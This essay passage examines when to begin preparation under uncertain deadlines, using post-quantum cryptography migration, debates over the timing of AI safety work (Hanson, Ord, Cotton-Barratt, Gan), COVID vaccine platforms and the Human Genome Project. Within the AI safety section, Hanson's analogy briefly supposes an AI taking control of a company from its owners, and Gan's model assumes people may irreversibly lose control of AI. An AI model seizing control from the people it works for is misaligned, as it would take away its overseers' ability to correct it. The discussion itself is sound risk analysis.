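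3. Discounting to the present multiplies this by e^(−*rt*).
4. Adding up over all future years gives *B*·*h*/(*h* + *r* + *δ*).

This is the most she should spend on it. With a hazard rate of 5 per cent, a discount rate of 3 per cent and no decay, the limit is 3 × 5/8, or about 1.9 years of work. With decay of 10 per cent a year, it falls to 3 × 5/18, or about 0.8 years.

The limit of 1.9 years is consistent with the upkeep rule. If the hazard rate stayed at 5 per cent, committing 15 per cent of her time until the idea came would also amount to 1.9 years in present value. But if the outlook gets worse, she can stop the upkeep, whereas the time spent on a one-off preparation is already gone.

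The formula treats the hazard rate as known, which makes the result a little too high. If she uses the whole range of rates she considers possible, with an average of 5 per cent, the limits fall from 1.9 to 1.5 years without decay and from 0.8 to 0.7 years with it. High rates raise the value less than low rates reduce it, because preparation can never be worth more than *B*, however soon the idea comes.

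Preparation also takes time. If it takes two years, there is a 9 per cent chance that the idea will arrive before she finishes, and she would then get only part of the benefit. Preparing in small pieces that are each useful alone is safer than preparing in a single large one.

If the hazard rate is constant or falling, a worthwhile one-off preparation is best done now, because delay only adds the risk of being too late. If the rate is rising, a researcher may do better to wait, particularly when the preparation loses value quickly. Preparation that loses 10 per cent of its value each year has lost almost two-thirds after a decade.

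### Inputs that nobody can measure

The formulas are simple, but their inputs are mostly guesses. The researcher's hazard rate of 5 per cent could be as low as 0.8 per cent if her problem resembles a famous conjecture, or about 8 per cent if somebody has removed an old obstacle. *B* is also hard to estimate, because someone who was ready when an idea came can't observe how she would have done without preparation. The researcher won't know how fast her preparation decays until she tries to use it.

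This table gives the most that preparation is worth when *B* is three years and the discount rate is 3 per cent.

| Hazard rate | Upkeep, share of time | One-off work, no decay | One-off work, 10% decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.6 years | 0.2 years |
| 5% | 15% | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 8% | 24% | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |

These limits are proportional to *B*, so they double if being ready is worth six years and fall by two-thirds if it is worth only one.

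From the top row to the bottom, the hazard rate and the limit on upkeep both rise tenfold, but the limit on one-off work without decay rises only about three and a half times. Work that keeps its value is still useful if the idea comes late, so its worth depends less on the date. The researcher therefore has more reason to trust a calculation that favours durable work than one that favours heavy upkeep.

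The discount rate matters more for durable work. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1 to 10 per cent lowers the limit from 2.5 years to 1.0 for work that does not decay, and from 0.9 years to 0.6 for work that decays at 10 per cent.

Her initial confidence in the hazard rate has the greatest effect on when to stop. The next table uses the same four starting beliefs as the earlier table on waiting times. A higher shape means she was surer of the rate.

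| Her belief about the rate at the start | Most upkeep worth paying now | When to stop paying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of it | 21% | Never |
| Shape 2 | 18% | After 26 years |
| Shape 1 | 15% | After 10 years |
| Shape ½ | 11% | After less than 2 years |

The limit for this year varies by a factor of about two. The stopping date ranges from less than two years away to never, even though nothing about the problem has changed. "Stop after ten years" is therefore a poor rule to follow literally and is more useful as a date for repeating the calculation.

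If, when she started, she also gave the idea a 20 per cent chance of not existing, her hazard rate is now only 3.3 per cent, and upkeep of 10 per cent just breaks even. Upkeep of 10 per cent also just breaks even if her hazard rate is still 5 per cent but she has overestimated *B* by a year.

She also can't predict what form the idea will take. If there is a one-in-three chance that her preparation will suit it, she should use one year for *B* instead of three. The limit on upkeep then falls to 5 per cent, and the limit on one-off work that doesn't decay falls to about seven months. In the running example, this uncertainty lowers the limit on upkeep as much as cutting the hazard rate to a third would, and it lowers the limit on one-off work that doesn't decay by more than that cut would.

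Some conclusions hold for nearly all of these guesses. Spending 1 per cent of her time (two or three days a year) staying in touch with the field is worthwhile unless the hazard rate is very low and readiness is worth very little. Spending a quarter of her time is not worthwhile in any row of either table. A one-off preparation that takes longer than *B* is never worthwhile as preparation, even if the idea is certain to come tomorrow.

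Between these extremes, the answer depends on numbers she can only guess. At 10 per cent upkeep, for example, reasonable people could disagree about whether to begin. With her original figures, the decision is worth only about ten weeks of output, so she should spend no more than a small fraction of that time on it.

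## Checking whether the results are needed by a date

In the running example, a researcher who is late loses some of her own output. Other problems have deadlines because people need the result before an event such as an epidemic or an attack. If they know when the event will happen, they can count back from that date to decide when to start, but the decision is harder if they don't.

### A threat that may come at any time

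Suppose the chance that a threat has not arrived after *t* years is 20/(20 + *t*), the same curve as for the researcher's enabling idea, so the median wait is 20 years. A defence takes five years to develop and is useless until it is finished. If she starts after *s* years, she finishes in year *s* + 5, and the probability that the threat has arrived by then is (*s* + 5)/(*s* + 25).

| Start | Threat comes before the start | Defence is too late | Chance of being late for someone who reaches the start safely |
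|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Year 5 | 20% | 33% | 17% |
| Year 10 | 33% | 43% | 14% |
| Year 15 | 43% | 50% | 13% |

Someone who plans for the median would start in year 15, five years before it. Her defence would then have a 50 per cent chance of being too late, compared with 20 per cent if she started today. In six out of seven cases where a year-15 start is too late, the threat would arrive before she began.

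The last column shows why waiting can look harmless. If the threat hasn't come by year 15, her chance of being late is only one in eight, lower than it is today. But there was a 43 per cent chance that the threat would come before then.

Nobody can observe how much time is left before the results are needed, so starting when the time left equals the time needed doesn't work here, though it is a sensible rule for an exam.

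The value of the defence also depends on when she starts:

1. If she starts today, the defence helps only if the threat comes after year 5.
2. For each later year, she multiplies the chance that the threat comes then by the loss she would prevent, and discounts the result at 3 per cent a year.
3. Adding these up gives 32 per cent of the loss, which is the most she should pay today.

If she repeats the calculation in year 15 and the threat hasn't come, she gets 28 per cent, because the years without it are evidence that it is less likely than she thought. So if she would pay for a defence in year 15, she should pay for it today, unless waiting makes it cheaper or better.

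Waiting may well improve her chances. A defence she starts today has an 80 per cent chance of being ready in time, and one she starts in year 15 has a 50 per cent chance. She therefore does better to wait until year 15 if early work is less than five-eighths as likely to succeed as later work. She also does better to wait two years if that would bring tools that cut the lead time from five years to two, since she would then finish in year 4 instead of year 5.

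### Encryption and quantum computers

Much of the internet's security depends on RSA, an encryption method that is safe only while nobody can factor a very large number, which has 617 digits in the common version, RSA-2048. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer factor such numbers. Nobody has built such a computer, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once one exists.

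The mathematician Michele Mosca put the resulting deadline into a short inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until somebody has the machine. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The two times must be added because people keep using the old encryption until the migration ends. A message sent on the last day, *y* years from now, must stay secret for another *x* years. If a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs 10 years to migrate, its records are safe only if the machine is at least 30 years away.

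Mosca's inequality uses a single number for *z*, although nobody knows its value. If the machine's arrival date followed the invented curve above, the hospital would have a 60 per cent chance of being too late. An organisation that also needs ten years to migrate, but must keep its data secret for only one year, would have a 35 per cent chance.

Quantum computers also threaten digital signatures, which show who issued a document or a software update. An attacker can't forge one without the machine, and recording today's signatures is of little use. So *x* is close to zero for most signatures, and people only have to replace the old method before the machine exists.

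The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its search for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. It chose a backup encryption method in 2025 and is still evaluating nine more signature methods, which it moved to a third round in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

The search takes a long time partly because other researchers need years to attack each candidate. In 2022, two mathematicians broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. It would have been far worse to find the flaw after many banks had installed SIKE.

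Choosing the standards is only the first part of the lead time. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports NIST's estimate that past transitions took 10 to 20 years. MeriTalk adds that NIST counts from the standard to full use, because companies have to build the new methods into products, and customers have to buy and install them. If this transition takes as long, it will end between 2034 and 2044, for a total lead time of 18 to 28 years from NIST's start in 2016. If NIST had started in 2026 and worked at the same speed, full use would come in 2044 at the earliest.

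In October 2026, NIST published its final plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who uses the old public-key methods after 2030 will have to accept the risk themselves, and NIST's standards will prohibit those methods after 2035. An executive order signed in June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for the US government's most sensitive systems, which must have new methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031. Putting key agreement first fits Mosca's inequality, since attackers can already collect encrypted data.

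### The falling cost of an attack

Estimates of the size of quantum computer an attacker would need have dropped quickly. A 2019 analysis put it at about 20 million physical qubits, the computer's basic units, running for eight hours. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google, who had worked on that analysis, lowered the estimate to under a million. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists a later design, Pinnacle, that needs fewer than 100,000. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* gave an estimate of 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days.

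Today's devices have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). They are further from breaking RSA than a gap of a factor of ten or so in qubit numbers would suggest, because the estimates assume much better qubits than anyone can now build in such numbers. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) says the newest estimate assumes that each qubit suffers a certain kind of error about once a century. If the error occurred once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. The work has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from Alice & Bob, a company that is developing this type of qubit and wants to persuade customers that the technology has a future.

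The designs also trade size against speed differently. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* cites a 2021 proposal that needed only 13,436 qubits but would have run for 177 days and required a special memory. The fast version of Alice & Bob's own design would take 75 minutes and use 610,530 qubits across ten machines.

Even with these caveats, the estimates show that *z* can shrink without any progress in hardware. Most of the fall in the estimates since 2019 came from better algorithms and better error correction. An organisation that tracks only the size of existing machines would miss this.

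Progress in the algorithms may also become harder to track, because researchers may withhold details and an attacker who finds a better algorithm has no reason to publish anything about it. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits could take only minutes to break a key in the elliptic-curve method that protects most cryptocurrencies. That is nearly a twentyfold reduction in qubits from earlier estimates. They withheld the circuits for the attack and instead published a mathematical proof that they have them. They argue that researchers should now stop publishing the details of better attacks but keep publishing estimates, so that people know how close the threat is.

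The people who most need a defence sometimes cannot use it. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins protected by an old type of lock that exposes the public key. If the owners have lost their private keys, nobody can move the coins to a safer lock before a quantum computer arrives.

Google, where most of these researchers work, has set a 2029 target for its own migration. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* quotes a Google analyst saying the time left "is shrinking". Google builds quantum computers and sells cloud services, so it has some interest in people taking the threat seriously, but it is also spending its own money on the defence.

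Not everybody needs to replace everything now. If the machine isn't built until 2070, people who migrate in 2029 will have bought new equipment and accepted slower computations decades before they needed to. NIST accepts that lower-risk uses can move later, and most encryption that relies on a shared secret key doesn't need replacing. Organisations that worry about undiscovered flaws in the new methods can combine them with the old ones, though this takes more computing. The case for moving early is strongest for data that must stay secret for decades.

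### Early work on AI safety

Cryptographers could test their defences without a quantum computer because Shor had described the attack in 1994. Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI have had much less information about the threat. For years they have disagreed about whether to start work before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will look like.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made a quantitative case for working on the early scenarios. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. He compared the safety problem that people would face if human-level AI came within 20 years ("soon") with the one they would face if it came 20 to 70 years away ("later"). Almost everyone then thought that later was more likely. His argument has three steps:

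1. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each doubling of the total work therefore adds about the same chance of solving it.
2. If so, the value of one extra year of work is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total amount of work that people will do before they need the answer.
3. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on the problem, and probably fewer of them will have done so. An extra year of work then counts for more.

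The value of work on the soon problem relative to the later one is the product of three ratios: how likely AI is to come soon rather than later, how useful today's work would be in the soon case relative to the later one, and how much more total work the later problem would receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate these, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less likely.

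In the first model, work today has no effect on how much others do. In his second model, early work attracts more work, and the total keeps growing exponentially. The third ratio is then the amount of work already done on the later problem divided by the amount done on the sooner one, which his colleagues estimated at 3. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which favors the later problem by about half. He expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models.

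The estimates came from five to eight people, who disagreed widely. If we multiply the lowest figures for the first model, work on the earlier problem is worth about an eighth as much as work on the later one. With the highest figures, it is worth about 150 times as much. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. His reason for giving early dates extra weight is more durable. People in 2040 can still work on a threat that comes in 2050, but not on one that came in 2030.

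His argument also answers a common objection to preparing for unlikely early dates, that the work will probably look like a waste. If a scenario has a 1 per cent chance, preparing for it will look pointless 99 per cent of the time, even if it was the right decision. He thought the fear of looking silly would make people do too little of this work.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued the other side. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he agreed that AI would at some point deserve a lot of effort, but thought that 2019 was too soon. He gave several reasons:

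- People will know more later about how AI systems work and where the economy uses them. Useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs.
- Money that people save now will have grown by the time they need it.
- Problems will probably show themselves before it is too late to deal with them.
- If people raise the alarm too early, the public may learn to ignore them.

He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He said building a field to study those problems then would have been crazy, because people should build a field only shortly before they need it.

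The analogy seemed apt to him because he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. He thought researchers who gave shorter estimates were unreliable, partly because their answers changed with the wording of the question.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson described the future he expected. Many competing firms would sell AI systems of similar ability, and these systems would improve gradually. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that took control of a company from its owners would be like a manager who did the same, and societies already have ways of dealing with disloyal managers and armies. Where a failure could hurt outsiders, he would rely on liability insurance.

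People who favor starting early can answer most of these arguments for waiting. The comparison to the year 1000 is misleading because we know in hindsight that people then were nearly a thousand years early. They would have needed to know that themselves to be confident in waiting. Liability insurance works for car crashes, but an insurer can't pay for a catastrophe that destroys the insurer too, and savings help only if there is still time to spend them.

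Hanson's point about concrete designs is harder to answer, because abstract work on an unknown kind of machine could easily fall below the five-eighths threshold in the example above. The case for starting early is much better for work such as training people, which is useful for more than one design. His worry about false alarms is also reasonable, and Cotton-Barratt shares a version of it.

### How much warning there will be

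The argument Hanson took most seriously came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI system might improve so fast that it overwhelmed everyone else before they could respond. All useful work would have to happen before then, and because nobody can predict when that will be, people would have to start early. Hanson agreed that this follows if the scenario is right, but he thought the scenario unlikely.

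His reason was that progress rarely comes in a few large jumps. As evidence, he noted that the most-cited papers in every field account for only a small part of its citations, and that locomotive speeds rose fairly smoothly from 1800. He granted that small technologies can advance in jumps, but said the jumps average out over something as broad as "mental tasks".

Lumpiness matters because it determines how wide the range of possible dates is. Suppose both sides agree that AI is 200 years away on average and that building a safety field takes 20 years.

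- If AI depends on one unpredictable breakthrough, it has about a half-per-cent chance of arriving each year. There is then a 10 per cent chance that it comes within 20 years, before a field started today is ready. A field started in year 180 would be too late with probability 63 per cent.
- If AI depends on thousands of small steps, the date might be fairly certain, say between 180 and 220 years from now. People could start in year 150 and finish with ten years to spare.

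Hanson made the first calculation himself in 2019 and said that a half-per-cent chance next year would justify doing something. But he rejected the calculation because he thought the second case was much closer to the truth. So the two sides could agree on the average date and still disagree about when to begin.

However, Hanson's conclusion does not follow from smooth progress alone. Smooth progress gives people warning, but the warning helps only if it comes early enough for them to finish the defence before the danger arrives. If an AI system improves steadily from harmless to dangerous in three years and the defence takes five years to develop, people who start work when the improvement begins will still finish two years late.

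### Models of spending and timing

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to combine most of these considerations in one model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and on influence over AI developers, and the unspent money grows. Research and influence both add to preparedness, but spending more in a single year brings diminishing returns. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so the first and last units of preparedness add little and the middle ones add a lot.

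The funder chooses the spending that gives the best overall chance of success, given her forecast for AGI. The table shows roughly what share of the money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places.

| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
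| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3 per cent. Their model includes Hanson's argument for saving, since unspent money grows, initially at an assumed 20 per cent a year. Spending more was still better in the model because the money is useless if AGI arrives before anyone spends it.

The bottom row shows when saving is best. If success is hard and AGI is far off, a small early effort falls on the flat part of the S-curve, so the funder does better to save until she can reach the steep part. If AGI is near, she has no time to save. The choice of schedule also matters less when success is hard and AGI is far off. With a median of 2050, the best schedule improves the result by under 2 per cent over spending a steady 4 per cent a year, compared with 39 per cent when difficulty is medium and the median is 2030.

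Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend quickly. Being able to spend a tenth of the money over six months improved the result by 36 per cent. It also slightly raised the best spending rate in their model, although it might be expected to favour saving. They called this unexpected, and it may depend on their other inputs.

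The inputs are guesses, and the model handles research by outsiders badly, a flaw that matters more the further away AGI is. It also allows only one funder, whose money grows predictably, whereas money saved for a later emergency can be lost before it is needed. Cook and Corlouer published the model on 24 October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, filed for bankruptcy 18 days later.

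A newer model, in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), covers a much shorter period. It considers one AI laboratory during the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, there is a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI if the laboratory develops it at full speed. The laboratory can pause development for a year and use its research computing for safety work, and Gan asks when the pause should begin.

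A month of pausing adds safety knowledge, which reduces all the danger still to come, but the laboratory keeps running its current model, which has some danger of its own. The net benefit of a short pause, per month, is

*m*·*A* − *w*.

Here *m* is the fraction by which a month of research reduces later hazard, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard of the current model. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, these are 0.086, 1.386 and 0.002, so a month of research reduces total hazard by a net 0.117. By month 16 the net benefit is negative, because the current model is by then so dangerous that running it for another month adds more hazard than a month of research removes.

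In the basic version, starting the year's pause at once is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Gan then adds the two effects that Hanson relied on:

- If safety research becomes three times as productive as the AI improves, starting at once is still best.
- If half of what researchers learn goes out of date instead, the best start moves to month 2, with almost no gain.
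- If both happen, the best start is just after month 9. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

Waiting is therefore better only when later research is more productive and early results also lose much of their value, and even then the benefit is very small. This is useful support for early work, but it applies narrowly. The model starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so even its early research happens later than any that Hanson or Cotton-Barratt discussed. It also assumes that everyone knows how long the dangerous period lasts, which leaves out the main reason for starting early under uncertainty.

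The numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If the research achieves nothing, pausing and then following the same development path only adds time at risk.

### Planning for 3 to 100 years

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that building up the field should come before most direct work. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, he argues that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. His forecast for AI that transforms the world has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away.

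He gives such a wide range because well-informed experts disagree, and nobody has good grounds for being sure that their own judgment is better than the others'. Each expert is also unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27 per cent chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

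Ord warns against responding to this uncertainty by picking whichever date is convenient. A mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because it's also credible that the volcano won't erupt. Ord also warns against waiting for the date to become clear, because he thinks it will probably stay unclear until AI is already changing the world.

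Besides advising people to hedge against an early date, he thinks that those already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first. The book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without that risk.

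These are the same odds as for the five-year defence above. On that curve, a one-year project has a 95 per cent chance of being in time, a five-year project 80 per cent and a ten-year project 67 per cent. A ten-year project is therefore the better choice if its result would be worth at least 1.43 times as much as a one-year project's. Good projects often differ in value by more than this, so the condition is fairly easy to meet.

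The comparison leaves out Cotton-Barratt's point that an extra year of direct work may count for more now, while few people are doing it. Ord accepts this and says it sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. He guesses, without offering data, that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

Ord's emphasis differs from Cotton-Barratt's partly because the field has changed. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought people were avoiding work on early scenarios. By 2026, Ord saw far more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, although he thought governments and most academics were still doing too little for early scenarios. Whether a researcher should favor early or late scenarios therefore depends on what others are already doing.

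Planning for a late date also changes what is worth doing. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies, the governments and the technology may all be different. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he was writing. Work that depends on today's systems or today's politicians may have lost value by then.

### What AI progress since 2019 settles

Hanson's dates have held up poorly. AI has often progressed faster than forecasters expected, and Ord's example of a long timeline is now Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work, far sooner than Hanson's century. Ord also mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that current systems already count as AGI, though he sets the bar higher. Hanson could still be right about AI that replaces people everywhere, but in 2026 it would be reckless to plan on having a century.

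Hanson has done better on lumpiness. So far, no single system has suddenly left all the others behind, and Gan uses an estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. This looks more like Hanson's picture of competing suppliers than Yudkowsky's picture of one decisive jump. The last steps might still go differently, because Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that are good enough to improve themselves, and smooth progress among weaker systems is only weak evidence about them.

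The record on early work is mixed. A researcher in 2015 who designed safety measures for a particular kind of AI would probably have chosen the wrong kind, since the design behind today's language models dates from 2017. This supports Hanson's view that useful work needs concrete systems to study. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recently argued that safety researchers can achieve much more now that they have current models to work with, which also supports Hanson's view. Gan finds Amodei's argument encouraging but points out that a regulator can't use it to judge how productive the research is.

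Early efforts to build a field look better. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. If everyone had waited for systems like today's before training anyone, the field would not have these practitioners yet. Ord knows many of them, so he is not a neutral judge, and it is hard to tell how much safer their work has made anyone.

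The progress since 2019 therefore undermines the claim that people had a century to prepare, but not the claim that much of the early technical work would be misdirected. It also doesn't settle whether serious problems will become apparent early enough to fix. That depends on how long the fixes take, and nobody has yet had to finish one by a real deadline.

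## Choosing early work that keeps its value

In AI safety, early efforts to train people seem to have kept more of their value than early technical work. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) gave reasons to expect this. Ord was writing about threats to humanity's survival, but researchers who still lack the idea that would make their problem feasible also have to choose which kinds of work to do long before anyone can use the results.

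### Ord's five considerations

Ord's main reason for working later is what he calls nearsightedness. People understand a distant problem poorly, so they can easily work on the wrong thing. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation was a better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She could have achieved more by waiting for this information, which was not available when she started.

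He also gives four reasons for working earlier:

- Course setting means checking whether a larger effort is going in the right direction. The sooner people correct a mistake, the less work they waste.
- Self-improvement includes education and better organisation. A skill is worth more to someone who has longer to use it, though Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by investing money or recruiting people.
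- Serial depth matters when work has to happen in stages. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and adding more builders doesn't change that.

He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If "later" means 25 to 35 years later, research loses between 6 and 9 per cent of its value for each year it comes too early. This is a little below the 10 per cent a year used for fast decay in the running example. However, only part of the loss is decay, because some of it comes from research on the wrong problem, which never had much value.

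Ord also thought that growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work, and that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later labour. To grow a hundredfold in 30 years, a movement must grow by about 17 per cent every year. Ord expected growth to level off once the people who are easiest to persuade had joined, so the hundredfold return requires either very fast growth or a very large pool of possible recruits. He offered no data for his estimates.

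Ord accepted some early research on specific problems, though he valued it more for its side effects than for its results. It can show whether a risk is credible and make the subject respectable enough for academics to work on it.

A reader of the Global Priorities Project's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this undervalued direct work. He wrote that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, but if you only talk about it, "you attract people who like to talk about research". He also thought concrete work teaches things that planning can't, much as programmers learn by writing a rough version and seeing what breaks. And a movement that saves its direct work for later may have disbanded by then.

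Another reader pointed out that people who start early take the easiest results, which leaves harder ones for everyone else. An early researcher may therefore contribute less than her list of results suggests, because others would have found the easy ones a few years later. This matters little if people need the results before then.

### Coronavirus vaccines

Researchers could develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly partly because they had already solved several of the problems for other viruses. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose of Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, about nine weeks later, and British regulators authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December.

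One of these problems concerned the spike, the protein that a coronavirus uses to enter a cell. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell, and by then it is probably too late for the immune system to stop the virus. A vaccine should therefore show the immune system the earlier, "prefusion" shape, but the spike doesn't reliably keep that shape by itself. *Domains and Functions of Spike Protein in SARS-Cov-2* describes two studies in which researchers held the spike in that shape by replacing two neighbouring amino acids, the units that make up a protein, with proline, a stiffer one.

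Researchers replaced two amino acids in HKU1, a virus that usually causes colds, and in the virus that causes MERS, a much deadlier disease that appeared in 2012. The two original amino acids differ between these viruses, but the same replacement worked in both. Vaccine designers could therefore make the same change at the matching place in the new coronavirus.

Another line of work concerned delivery. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that a person's cells use to make a viral protein. Developers can target another virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the rest of the vaccine the same. According to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*, several decades of research led to the first small trial of an mRNA influenza vaccine in 2015.

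*Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian, 2021) calls such a reusable method a platform and distinguishes it from research on a prototype pathogen, a virus that people study because a dangerous relative may appear later. MERS served as a prototype for the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers had tested an mRNA vaccine against MERS in mice, using a formulation similar to Moderna's later one. Oxford's group had given a MERS vaccine to people in a small safety trial, which let them begin large trials of their COVID-19 vaccine sooner. The MERS work had not yet reached its stated goal of a licensed vaccine when the new virus appeared, but other people could use much of what it had produced.

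It is less clear how much time the preparation saved. *Stabilizing Prefusion SARS-CoV-2 Spike by Destabilizing the Postfusion Conformation* notes that the vaccine based on a chimpanzee virus (Oxford's) used the natural spike, without the two prolines. That vaccine still worked. Chinese companies also began trials of vaccines made from killed virus, a very old method, in April 2020, only about a month after Moderna. One of them, Sinovac, had some preparation too, since it had tested a SARS vaccine on people in 2004. The killed-virus vaccines protected people less well in trials than the mRNA vaccines did, so the earlier research may have done more to improve the vaccines than to bring forward the first trial. Monrad and colleagues also credit unprecedented spending and the very high number of infections, which helped the trials produce answers quickly.

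Much other preparation has been less useful. Monrad and colleagues noted in early 2021 that decades of research on DNA vaccines, another platform, had produced licensed vaccines only for animals. India authorised one for people that August. Work on most other virus families has not yet been needed in an outbreak.

Monrad and colleagues want researchers to study prototypes from each of the main virus families that infect people. Suppose there are twenty such families, each costs the same to study, and only one causes a pandemic in the next thirty years. The programme is worthwhile if being ready for that pandemic is worth more than the cost of studying all twenty families, even though 95% of the spending will look wasted. A pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, so this condition is not hard to meet.

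A platform avoids some of this apparent waste because developers can use it against several virus families. It doesn't suit every virus, however, and developers still have to check each new vaccine for problems such as making the disease worse. Cherian worked for CEPI, which had funded some of the platforms, so the three are not neutral about their value. But their argument for preparing against many viruses doesn't depend on how much time the coronavirus work saved.

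### The Human Genome Project

In 1987 a committee of American scientists considered whether the country should sequence the human genome, which means reading all 3 billion units of human DNA in order. This was slow and expensive with the methods of the day. The job looked somewhat like a computation that would take less time on next year's computer, except that better sequencing methods would not come on schedule unless somebody developed them.

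In *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a National Research Council committee recommended starting with maps. A map shows where genes and other recognisable pieces of DNA lie along the chromosomes, without giving the whole sequence. Laboratories were then searching for one gene at a time, each repeating much of the others' work, so the committee expected a shared map to soon save more work than it took to make. It wanted much of the early money spent on better methods and advised against large-scale sequencing until those methods were ready.

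It still proposed pilot sequencing projects, each of which would read about a million units in a row, five to ten times the longest stretch anyone had read. Nobody knew, for example, whether repeated sections would make it hard to put the pieces in order, and the committee thought they could find out only by trying it at that scale. The forum reader made the same argument about concrete work, but the committee added a limit on how much to do.

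Maynard Olson, a geneticist on the committee, had spent years mapping yeast DNA. In *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine*, Olson (2017) recalls that the members had sequenced only a few thousand units of DNA between them. He knew that simply scaling up the technology of 1987 would fail, but he was optimistic because many people were developing better techniques. The committee also had to describe the difficulty carefully, because the job would seem premature if it sounded too hard, and nobody would see a need for a special effort if it sounded too easy.

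The work went roughly in the recommended order:

- In September 1994 the project completed a genetic map with 3,000 markers, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive. The goal had been 600 to 1,500.
- In January 1996 the American programme announced grants for pilot sequencing of human DNA.
- About three years later, full-scale sequencing began. By then the pilots had produced finished sequence for close to 10 per cent of the genome and cut the cost to 20 to 30 cents a unit, as NHGRI, the American genome institute, reported.
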